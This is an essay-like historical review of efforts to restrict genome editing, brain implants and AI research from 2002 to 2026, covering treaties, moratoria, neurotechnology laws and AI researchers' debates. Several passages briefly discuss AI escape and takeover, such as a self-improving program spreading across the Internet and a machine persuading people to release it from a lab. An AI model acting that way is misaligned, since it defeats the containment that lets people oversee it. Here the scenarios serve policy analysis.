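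Controls also worked better when people could tell what was forbidden. Everyone in a small field knew which experiments the 1974 letter covered, but under the 2026 policy two competent reviewers could classify the same proposal differently.

Even where all these conditions held, the halts depended on researchers wanting to remain respected scientists. One determined researcher has since defied a broad consensus against heritable genome editing. None of these pauses had to restrain a government that wanted a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention was meant to do that, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union's biological weapons program.

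## Proposals to limit changes to human bodies and minds, 2002–2026

Most of the scientists who halted biological research wanted to prevent accidents or the creation of weapons. Other critics objected to redesigning people even if the technology worked as intended. They focused on genetic engineering because, in 2002, genetically engineered children seemed likely to arrive much sooner than minds joined to computers.

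### A treaty to preserve the human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) published a draft treaty from a September 2001 conference at Boston University. It would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately altered in an inheritable way. Countries would also have to regulate their fertility clinics and embryo laboratories, and could not join with reservations.

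The draft allows most research. A scientist could still edit an embryo in a dish, as long as nobody tried to start a pregnancy with it, and doctors could still make genetic changes in a patient's blood or muscle, which the patient's children don't inherit. Trying to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo is much easier to define than Joy's GNR or dangerous gain-of-function research. But none of the forecasters' main routes to merger involves a pregnancy, so implants, nanoscale robots and uploading would have stayed legal.

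Annas and colleagues thought safety alone justified the treaty. Attempts to clone animals led to a successful pregnancy only 3 to 5 percent of the time, and about a third of the resulting offspring died shortly before or after birth. Annas and colleagues also argued that no scientist or company has the right to alter the species without asking everyone else. A ban would shift the burden of proof to people who wanted to engineer children, because they would first have to persuade others to change the law.

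They also argued that enhancement could lead to war. They predicted that successful enhancement would create a new species, whose members might consider ordinary people fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might kill the new species first. The Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that there would more likely be a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with everyone else. He added that the tallest 90 percent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent, and that laws and institutions help prevent this.

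Bostrom is convincing about modest changes. Species usually separate when two groups stop having children together, and a gene for a better memory wouldn't stop people from doing so. He admitted that a being able to take over the planet would be a different matter, and suggested that superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. He wrote that anyone launching such a machine should have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative, which is much the same burden of proof that he rejected for genetic changes.

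The drafters left enforcement mostly for later. They wanted two new international crimes and a monitoring body that could enforce the bans by "announcing and denouncing" violators. In a footnote they mentioned an objection from Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA and favoured genetic engineering. Stock thought every country would have an economic reason to defect and capture the market. He was probably right about clinics, which could start selling to foreigners at once. National rivalry is a weaker motive, since a country that engineered cleverer children would have to wait about twenty years for them to start work.

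The treaty failed, and so did a simpler one. France and Germany had proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning children, a practice hardly any government defended. But governments disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, a dispute the political scientist Fukuyama (2002) had already described in *Gene Regime*. The UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the same disagreement stalled a ban in the US Congress. Still, nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. The norm against cloning people has held without a treaty because it looks dangerous and few parents want it.

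### Equality and human nature

In a talk about his book *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002), who sat on President Bush's bioethics council, argued that equal rights rest on the fact that people everywhere are much alike. He quoted Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. He said that women and black Americans won political rights as others realised that they were not naturally inferior. In his view, if rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, some natural inequalities would become real and the principle of equality might lose its basis.

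Hughes (2007), in *Beyond Human Nature*, attacked the idea of human nature behind this argument. Fukuyama had attributed human dignity to "Factor X", a whole made up of reason, language, emotion, consciousness and other qualities, and declined to single out any one of them. Hughes considered this convenient for Fukuyama, because if human nature were a list of qualities, people could improve them one at a time. He also asked why shifting the whole bell curve of intelligence to the right should divide society.

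Hughes (2004) argued in *Humanism for Personhood, and against Human-Racism* that rights belong to persons, and that a person is any being that can think, feel and be aware of itself, whether human, ape or machine. Bostrom added that one group can gain respect without another losing it, as happened when Western societies extended full moral status to women and to people who weren't white.

Both sides rely on the same history. If rights spread only because people found out that supposed differences were false, real differences could reverse the process. But people with severe mental disabilities also have rights, so equality already survives large differences in ability, which counts against Fukuyama. However, Hughes's bell curve moves as a whole only if everyone gets the enhancement. Annas and colleagues dismissed that as "pie in the sky" when, by their figure, fewer than one person in ten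 had access to modern medical care. Who gets enhancements therefore remains a serious worry, although making them widely available, as Bostrom recommends in *Transhumanism*, might address it as effectively as a ban would.

Fukuyama's argument about longer lives doesn't depend on Factor X. He thought life extension would be good for individuals but disastrous for society, because people rarely change their outlook after about thirty and institutions renew themselves as generations die. Workers might have to compete for jobs with their own great-great-grandparents. That could well happen, but fixed terms of office and limits on seniority would deal with much of the problem and do less harm than preventing people from living longer.

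Fukuyama's proposals were also less sweeping than his critics suggested. He wanted to ban reproductive cloning outright but favored mostly regulation for everything else, and unlike Joy, he did not want to stop the growth of scientific knowledge. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* describes his proposal for a new American agency with authority over all biotechnology research and development, whoever paid for it. The agency would have closed the gap that let Genentech, and later Boston University, work outside the funders' rules.

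Fukuyama's proposed agency would have had to separate therapy from enhancement, which is hard, as his own example of Ritalin shows. The drug helps children who can't function without it, but doctors also prescribe it to restless children whom a more interesting class might have helped. A regulator can control what doctors prescribe the drug for, but because both uses rely on the same research, it can't easily stop research on enhancement without also stopping research on treatment.

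Fukuyama made one good point about enforcement when he wrote that no law is leakproof, and that nobody proposes to legalise murder just because murders still happen. This argument holds for the dangers he had in mind, because a few hundred illegally engineered children would not destroy political equality. It doesn't hold for Joy's, because a single plague might cause the disaster Joy feared. A ban on enhancement can therefore succeed with far less verification than a ban on dangerous replicators, and it can still work if a few countries refuse to join. Fukuyama expected any such countries to be in Asia.

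### Children who cannot refuse

The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued for such limits in his 2003 book *Enough*. His essay *Design-a-kid* (McKibben, 2003) asks readers to imagine that their parents had engineered them to be devout. They would live a life of faith without knowing whether it was really theirs. Growing up largely means rebelling against what one's parents wanted, and he thought it would be harder to rebel against proteins that one's own cells never stop making than to stop taking a drug such as Prozac.

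He opposed changes that children inherit. In a 2003 Salon interview, *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough*, he accepted gene therapy for existing patients and embryo screening for tragic diseases such as cystic fibrosis. He also thought a ban would be easier to achieve than action on climate change, because nobody had engineered a child yet and the economy didn't depend on doing so.

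*Enough Already*, Ronald Bailey's review of the book in Reason, pointed out that nobody consents to their genes now. Even identical twins, who share all their genes, correlate only 60 to 70 percent in traits such as intelligence and personality. Bostrom answered similar arguments by the German philosophers Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas. Jonas feared that the living would hold power over defenceless descendants, and Bostrom replied that the descendants would have better technology and could undo whatever they disliked. Habermas worried about people knowing that someone had programmed them, and Bostrom replied that a person with chosen genes has as much choice in life as a person with random ones.

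McKibben's argument depends on genes being very powerful. If they can't determine whether a child is devout, the parents will have wasted their money and the child will be free. But Bostrom's remedy probably comes too late for the child, since an adult can't grow up again with a different brain. None of these replies removes the simpler problem that an editing mistake can pass to every later generation, without the consent of anyone who bears the risk.

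This objection is weak when applied to merger, because an adult who volunteers for a brain implant bears most of the risk, and a surgeon may be able to remove the implant later.

Since 2003, some American companies have begun ranking embryos by predicted intelligence, using the kind of screening McKibben accepted for serious disease. The likely enhancement is small because parents can choose only among the few embryos they have. A ban on editing doesn't apply because the embryos are selected, not edited.

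McKibben believed that people could give up a technology because self-restraint sets them apart from other animals. In *Enough*, he cited Ming China, which burned its ocean-going fleet; Tokugawa Japan, which outlawed guns; and the Amish. Bailey objected that autocrats made the choice in China and Japan, while the Amish decide only for themselves and let their neighbours drive cars. He concluded that anyone who dislikes enhancement can decline it.

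In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity*, the historian Bess (2016) argued that enhancement may be hard to decline. If enhanced people set the standard at work, everyone else will have to keep upgrading to stay employable, much as they do with software. Bess also worried about the speed of the change, which he expected to take four or five decades, or a century at most, whereas earlier changes, such as the move from hunting to farming, took centuries or longer. He proposed postponing radical self-modification and human-level AI until society had had time to gauge the consequences and adapt.

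Postponement has advantages over a ban, because countries could agree to it without agreeing about human nature and could change their minds later. But Bess did not say who would impose the delay, what would end it or which modifications count as radical. He also expected the transformation to arrive piecemeal over many decades, so there might never be an obvious moment to stop. Heritable editing has a clearer stopping point, because an edited embryo is either implanted or not.

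### The edited children and the calls for a moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 had called any such attempt irresponsible. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) summarises a talk in which the Stanford law professor Henry Greely said that He had served three years in jail and was doing gene-editing research again, without the Chinese government's support. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

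The rules did not stop He Jiankui, though he was later punished under them. Bill Joy had counted on whistleblowers, yet several foreign scientists knew of the plan or the pregnancy for months, and the public learned of it only after a journalist found the trial's registration. The work didn't require an unusual building that an inspector might notice. Edits can also be hard to detect after birth. These edits didn't match any known natural variant, but if someone copied a common variant, an inspector would have to test the parents as well as the child to detect the edit.

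The punishment may still have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce gene-edited babies, and the Russian health ministry said doing so would be premature. No other group is publicly known to have repeated the Chinese experiment.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. One of them was Paul Berg, who had organised the recombinant DNA moratorium 45 years earlier. They asked governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then allow it, but only after public notice and debate. Laboratory research that didn't lead to a birth could continue throughout.

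The next call came largely from the industry. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced that the alliance and two scientific societies wanted a ten-year global halt to human germline editing. One of the societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of safety evidence, the few cases in which editing would be useful, and the absence of ethical agreement. Gene therapy companies give up very little by supporting the halt, because they treat existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage their business. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures.

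Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* describes the practice as already banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world. A 1997 Council of Europe convention forbids introducing heritable changes and binds about 30 countries, though not Britain or Germany, which have their own laws. The American ban is indirect. Nobody may run a trial with edited embryos without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress has used a clause in its annual spending bills to stop the agency from considering applications for such trials. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and it does not stop privately funded work on embryos in a laboratory.

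Companies have begun to use that freedom. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) condemned commercial efforts to normalise the practice and rejected claims that the technology was ready. The evidence so far supports this position. According to a June 2026 report that ISCT lists, base editing, a more precise method than He Jiankui's, fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others. If a method becomes reliable, the safety argument will weaken and the moratorium will depend on arguments about equality and consent, which have persuaded far fewer people.

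### What brain-computer interfaces can do

Brain-computer interfaces, which record from or stimulate the brain and exchange signals with a computer, are the closest existing technology to human-machine merger. The most impressive ones restore speech.

1. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech.
2. The patient tries to say sentences shown on a screen, while a computer records the signals.
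3. Software learns which patterns go with which speech sounds.
4. When the patient tries to say something new, the software identifies the likely sounds, and a language model turns them into likely words.

In 2023 a Stanford team's implant reached 62 words a minute but got about one word in four wrong. In 2025 Card and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease had used his implant at home for thousands of hours, communicating at about 56 words a minute with very few errors. The same year, Littlejohn and colleagues gave a woman paralysed by a stroke a synthetic voice that spoke almost as soon as she tried to speak, at about 47 words a minute. Each study had one participant. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had about 20 people in its trials by early 2026, most of them using the device to control a computer.

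For comparison, people talk at about 150 words a minute. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 56 words a minute, at six characters per word including the space, is between 5 and 6 bits per second. In 1993, Vinge thought that sending 100 bits per second into the brain would be useful to patients. Today's speech implants carry far less, and they carry it out of the brain.

Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Cochlear implants have given more than a million people some hearing, and stimulating the brain's touch area can make a paralysed person feel an edge moving across a finger. But nobody knows how to send a memory or the meaning of a sentence. The best devices read what a person is trying to say or do, in some cases after weeks or months of practice. They don't improve memory or let two minds think as one, so merged minds are still a very long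 way off.

Researchers have started to decode words that people did not mean to say. Kunz and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity from four people while they imagined speaking, and decoded some imagined sentences with up to 74 percent accuracy. The device could sometimes detect numbers that participants were silently counting. To prevent unintended decoding, the team tested a password that the user had to think of before decoding would begin.

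### What the neurotechnology laws restrict

Such results explain why lawmakers have concentrated on privacy. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a consumer headset and sued its maker, Emotiv, for keeping his brain data. In 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered the company to delete the data. Emotiv had argued that it could use anonymous recordings for research, but the court held that this required specific consent.

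UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises governments to require informed consent, to protect workers from brain monitoring by their employers, and to avoid non-medical use on children. It covers research as well as products, but it is not binding and does not call for a halt to any line of work.

In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses or intends to use it to identify a person. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so it doesn't cover software that guesses a person's mood from the way they type.

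| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment, 2021 | Use of brain data and of technology on people | Researchers need specific consent to reuse data |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Nothing directly, since it only advises governments | Calls for consent and ethical review |
| US state laws, 2024–2025 | What companies do with neural data | Very little |
| FDA device rules | Testing and selling implants | Can stop an unsafe human trial |

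The only strong control on research in the table is the requirement that American companies get the FDA's permission before they test a brain implant in people. It is also the oldest control listed, and it has nothing to do with merger. The agency turned Neuralink down in 2022 over safety concerns and approved the company's first human trial in 2023. It considers whether a device is safe enough for the patient, not whether society would be better off without enhanced people. None of these rules would forbid inventing a safe implant that doubled a healthy person's memory, though such an implant would raise all of Fukuyama's questions.

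### Merger as protection from superintelligence

Some technologists think restricting merger would be dangerous. Musk has argued since about 2016 that people will become irrelevant beside advanced AI unless they merge with it. He says people are already partly merged with their phones, but the connection is slow because they have to type with their thumbs. He founded Neuralink to build a faster connection. Kurzweil and Max More had already proposed merger as a way to keep up with machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger was probably the best case for humanity.

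At a meeting about a film on Kurzweil, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, questioned whether AI would improve slowly enough for merger to work. Wood, in *Future Technology*, reports that Tallinn compared advanced AI to an express train and merger to trying to hitch a lift on it. Tallinn gave three reasons to expect a sudden jump:

- AI doesn't need exponential progress to continue for ever. It only needs to reach the point where computers write software better than people do, after which they can improve themselves.
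- A single discovery can make an enormous difference. Andrew Wiles surprised everyone in 1993 by announcing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem more than three centuries old.
- Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the right program. When they find it, it will run on computers far faster than it needs, and it could take over many more through the Internet.

The software argument repeats Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and has the same weakness, which is that improvements may get harder to find. Wiles is a poor example of a sudden jump because he had worked on the proof for seven years, mostly in secret, and built on decades of other people's mathematics. His case does show that outsiders can be badly surprised by work they can't see. The hardware argument has held up only in part. AI developers have used the largest computers they could get all along, so there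 was no great stock of unused power that one clever program could have used. But a developer that has trained a model can run a great many copies of it at the same time.

Human-machine merger faces serious obstacles even without a sudden jump in AI capability. Between 2023 and 2025, speech implants became far more accurate but no faster. Language models already wrote much faster than anyone speaks, and they became far more capable over the same period. Implanting all eight billion people would also take more than 300 years if surgeons operated on 25 million a year, roughly the number who have cataract operations. The nanoscale robots Kurzweil predicts would avoid surgery, but nobody has built them.

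A faster connection between a person and a machine might not help much, because the person would still think at human speed. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person could only approve its decisions without understanding them, which is close to the dependence that Kaczynski described. A connection that could put ideas into someone's head would also let a hostile or badly designed machine influence them.

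The claim that merger will protect people is a poor reason to leave AI research unrestricted. If Musk and Kurzweil are right that people need to merge with machines to keep up with AI, people need time to develop the implants, and slowing AI is the most direct way to get that time. Bess's proposal to postpone both technologies would not help people keep up, since they would be no better connected to machines when the delay ended.

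## AI researchers and lawyers consider limits on AI research, 2005–2022

In the years just after Bill Joy's essay, most of the argument about slowing AI took place in magazines and newspapers, although a slowdown would affect AI researchers first. From 2005, some researchers discussed the question at their own meetings. Nearly all of them wanted to make the machines safe and continue the research.

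### Bringsjord and machine ethics

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gave a keynote lecture at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics and later turned it into a journal article. He argued that Joy's case fails, at least for AI and robotics. He attacked the premise that a person is ultimately software that can run in one body or another. He wrote that Joy, Moravec and Hillis all assumed this, and that it is a pretty big assumption.

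Bringsjord asked his readers whether they would let somebody download them into a machine. To be reassured, they would need a description of what it feels like to be them, in terms an outsider could check. He thought scientists were nowhere near having one. He conceded that someone with an atom bomb about to explode beneath them might try downloading out of desperation.

This is a good reason to distrust uploading, but Joy distrusted it too. The argument does little to counter his main fear, because a machine can kill people without being conscious or containing anyone's mind.

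Bringsjord also made a bolder argument against the theory that minds are computers. If the theory were true, he reasoned, the world's best scientists should have built a computer with human mental powers within some number of years after 1950. More than 50 years had passed, and no machine could converse like a sharp toddler. He had asked believers how many years of failure would make them doubt the theory, and none had given him a number. Fifty seemed enough to him, but the theory doesn't imply any particular timeline, and today's language models converse far better than a toddler. Bringsjord had added that his case against Joy didn't depend on this argument.

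Joy thought nobody could guarantee in advance how intelligent robots would behave. Bringsjord proposed a way to give such a guarantee in his slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006).

1. People choose an ethical theory or a set of rules.
2. Logicians translate it into deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory.
3. Programmers turn the logic into working software.
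4. The robot acts only if the software can prove that the action is permissible, and people can read the proof in plain English.

His example is a hospital in 2020. One robot looks after a patient on life support, and another looks after a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. Under one code, the first robot would end the life support and the second would delay the drug. Another code forbids both actions, and the software can prove that this second code leads to the best outcome.

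A proof like this is reliable only if the facts it starts from are correct and complete. The software could prove that giving the painkiller is permissible when nobody has recorded the patient's allergy to it. The method also requires a robot that makes its decisions through explicit logic, and nobody can translate the workings of a modern neural network into that kind of logic. A builder who meant harm would leave the logic out, just as he would leave out the Foresight Institute's safeguards for nanomachines.

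Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, likewise presented ethical machines as a more realistic solution than relinquishment. Bill Hibbard (2005) of the University of Wisconsin, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines by law, because he feared the machines would end the rough equality of intelligence among people. The symposium to which he submitted the paper rejected it and offered him a poster instead.

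In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that almost everyone at the symposium wanted to build ethics out of logic. He considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, the essence of intelligence. Later practice was closer to his view, as AI companies now use reinforcement learning to shape how their models behave. But a regulator would find it much harder to inspect a machine's motives than to check whether a nanomachine carries its own plans.

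### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but not Joy or Kurzweil.

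AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of "computer-based intelligences", and referred to Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. It also asked the panel to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. The guidelines could have included limits on research, but nobody asked the panel whether any research should stop.

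After several months of discussion by e-mail and telephone, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Six presented highlights that July in a session at IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference. The chairs published their findings in August.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. It also wanted researchers to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why scientists felt comfortable. It didn't call for limits on any research.

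The chairs gave very little of that explanation themselves. Some panellists also said that researchers needed a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and that technical work would help them understand how likely one was. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to reassure the public, because it is too early to tell people that an event is improbable if nobody has yet defined it well enough to study its likelihood.

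The panel was much more cautious about crime. It knew of no malicious use of advanced AI but still recommended defensive research. It thought criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that studied people over a long period and then acted in secret. Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the lack of evidence reassured the panel about loss of control but not about crime, though presumably the members found crime easier to imagine.

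The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its association with the recombinant DNA meeting of 1975, but they stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium, amid fast and alarming developments, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which AI researchers found a little disappointing. That pace was a fair reason not to call an emergency halt in 2009, but it didn't justify putting off a discussion of limits, because rules are easier to agree on before companies have products to protect, as the biologists had found.

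The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) gave a more dramatic account a month before the chairs published theirs. It opened with computer scientists "debating whether there should be limits on research" that might lead to loss of control. Further down, it reported that they generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. They were more worried about robots that kill autonomously, lost jobs, and criminals who might use a speech synthesiser to pass as a human being. (Fraud with cloned voices is now common.)

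According to the newspaper, some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, but the chairs' report contains no such proposal. Sealed rooms worked for recombinant DNA research because a germ has to get out physically, but a program can leave through any network connection, and people can copy it. Vinge had also warned that a clever enough machine might persuade people to let it out.

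Tom Mitchell told the newspaper that he had gone to the meeting very optimistic about AI and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came away wanting to speak out, particularly about the vast amounts of data that organisations collect on people's private lives.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk he gave about five years after the 2009 meeting, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. He said a good fraction of researchers had since changed their view, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. That one advance could change their view within five years suggests that the panel's lack of concern in 2009 was not strong evidence about the following decades.

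Stanford University hosts a much longer successor to the panel, which Horvitz (2014) described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The study's first report, in 2016, still opposed regulating AI in general, on the grounds that AI has no clear definition and that the risks differ from one use to another. Joy had the same difficulty with GNR. It is an objection to a law on "AI" but not to a narrower law, such as one on machines that redesign themselves.

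### McGinnis on power and detection

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought that governments should speed up AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he accepted that machines with a general human capacity for abstract thought were plausible, and expected computers to match the brain's hardware capacity between 2025 and 2030. But he pointed out that Joy's relinquishment would require specific legal prohibitions, which he was sure would fail.

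One of his two reasons was that no country would give up the military advantage of computing on its own. Computing had become central to war, and the American military had gone from ten Predator drones in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. If the United States gave up that advantage, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to develop AI. A worldwide agreement would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, which Iran and North Korea had resisted.

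The other reason was that AI research is hard to detect. A nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, while AI could be developed in many ways, some of them still undiscovered. McGinnis wrote that people can do the research "in a garage". Even a government trying to stop only its own residents would have trouble.

Either premise could be true without the other. Rivals that badly want a technology may still accept limits on it if they can watch one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 with missile launchers that their satellites could count. A ban can also survive when cheating is easy to hide but brings little advantage. Most countries seem to have kept the ban on biological weapons under roughly those conditions, though the Soviet Union did not. A ban is least likely to work when both premises are true, and McGinnis needed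 both to call it a "nonstarter".

His examples support only the premise about power. Other countries had found out about the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea well before 2010, but they struggled to persuade those governments to stop.

McGinnis's premise about detection has weakened since he wrote, because today's AI data centres would not fit in a garage. It still partly holds, since people can develop better algorithms or modify a released model with modest equipment. McGinnis sensibly limited part of his claim to "current levels of technology".

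He dismissed Joy's idea of an oath for scientists. He argued that many would refuse it because they didn't share Joy's forecasts, that governments would not let their scientists honour it, and that industry would pay people to ignore it. His strongest objection was that even a scientist who wanted to comply couldn't tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI, which would not decide on its own to harm people. He admitted that a prize would be difficult because officials could not write clear requirements for friendly AI or even describe the finished product. He suggested that panels of computer and cognitive scientists judge proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The panels would pick projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

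He hoped that friendly AI would keep a lead in computing power and help people deal with more dangerous versions. This hope conflicts with his garage scenario, because if a few people with little money can do the decisive work, no government programme is certain to stay ahead of them. If staying ahead does take huge resources, the leading projects will be large and few, and inspectors could find them.

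McGinnis also thought the technical problem was manageable. He wrote that evolution made animals selfish but will not make AI, so a machine is more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile to them. Programmers, he argued, can correct that indifference by having the machine weigh human values. He was right that hostility isn't the main worry, but he gave no method for making a machine weigh human values, and nobody has yet shown one that works reliably in very capable systems.

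### Does delay achieve anything?

Another of McGinnis's reasons for hurrying was that AI would help society judge every other new technology. It could act as a "fire alarm" for dangers from nanotechnology and biotechnology that people might overlook. If so, restricting AI could make the world less safe.

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order.

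Bostrom later stated the point about prevention more generally. Under his "technological completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Delay can still be useful if the conjecture is true, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, and that each year with the technology but not the defence carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

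| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Delay both by ten years | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 18% |
| Delay only the danger by eight years | Year 18 | Year 20 | 2 | 4% |
| Speed up only the defence by eight years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4% |

The dangerous technology arrives in every row, consistent with the conjecture, but two of the policies remove most of the risk. Delaying everything equally only postpones the danger in this example, though an extra decade of life for everyone also has some value.

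The conjecture is also weaker than it looks, because "eventually" sets no date. A two-century ban would be consistent with it, and no failure to build something could ever refute it. It is also about capabilities rather than particular designs. If factories of specialised machines can make whatever self-copying machines could make, people may gain that capability without ever building a machine that copies itself. So Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment could succeed even if Bostrom is right.

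Deciding which technologies are protective is harder. McGinnis counted AI as a defence and Joy counted it as a danger, so the same principle would lead McGinnis to speed it up and Joy to slow it down. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom partly agreed with both. He preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help with nanotechnology's risks, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. But he also wanted more time to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one.

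Research on controlling AI often also makes AI more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings, partly to get machines to do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with this method to those of a model more than 100 times as large trained without it. This was progress on control, but the method also helped turn language models into a popular product, which brought in money to build more powerful ones. Delaying AI development works best when safety research can continue without better AI systems to study, and nobody knows how much safety research can be done that way.

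### Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdicts

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, published in a physics journal in 2015, surveys proposals for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote the survey with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

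Sotala and Yampolskiy criticized bans most strongly. One proposal they discussed, by the computer scientist Anthony Berglas, was to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. They did not consider relinquishment viable, saying that it had the same problems as regulation to a greater degree and that nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-purpose technology like AGI.

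They seem to be right about the history, but their argument depends heavily on the words "for good". The recombinant DNA halt was never meant to be permanent. The lack of permanent bans is only weak evidence against a moratorium of five or ten years, which may be long enough for differential development.

They generally supported regulation, which might include boards that review the dangers of proposed research. They reasoned that many technologies had been regulated internationally with success and that an arms race over AGI would be among the worst possible outcomes. They admitted they did not know which kind of regulation would work best. Regulation and a ban are also less distinct than their verdicts suggest, since a board that refuses every dangerous project has in effect imposed a moratorium.

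More surprisingly, they listed merging with machines beside regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term. Their doubts included whether enhanced people would remain human in any important sense and whether competition would change them further. A decade later, merger looks like the worst of their choices, because AI has improved far faster than brain implants. Bostrom had also warned in *Superintelligence* that scientists trying to upload the brain might learn enough about it to build brain-like AI first. Work on uploading could then speed up the arrival of the machines it was supposed to help people keep up with.

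### The 2015 letter and the 2017 principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers. The signatories wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and recommended more research on making them robust and beneficial. They did not ask anyone to stop their research, and they said that AI might help to end disease and poverty.

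A longer document that accompanied the letter divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification**, which here means proving that engineers built a system correctly, and not checking whether countries keep an agreement.
- **Validity**, or whether a correctly built system will behave well in practice.
- **Security** against people who try to manipulate the system.
- **Control**, or whether people can still correct a system after it starts to go wrong.

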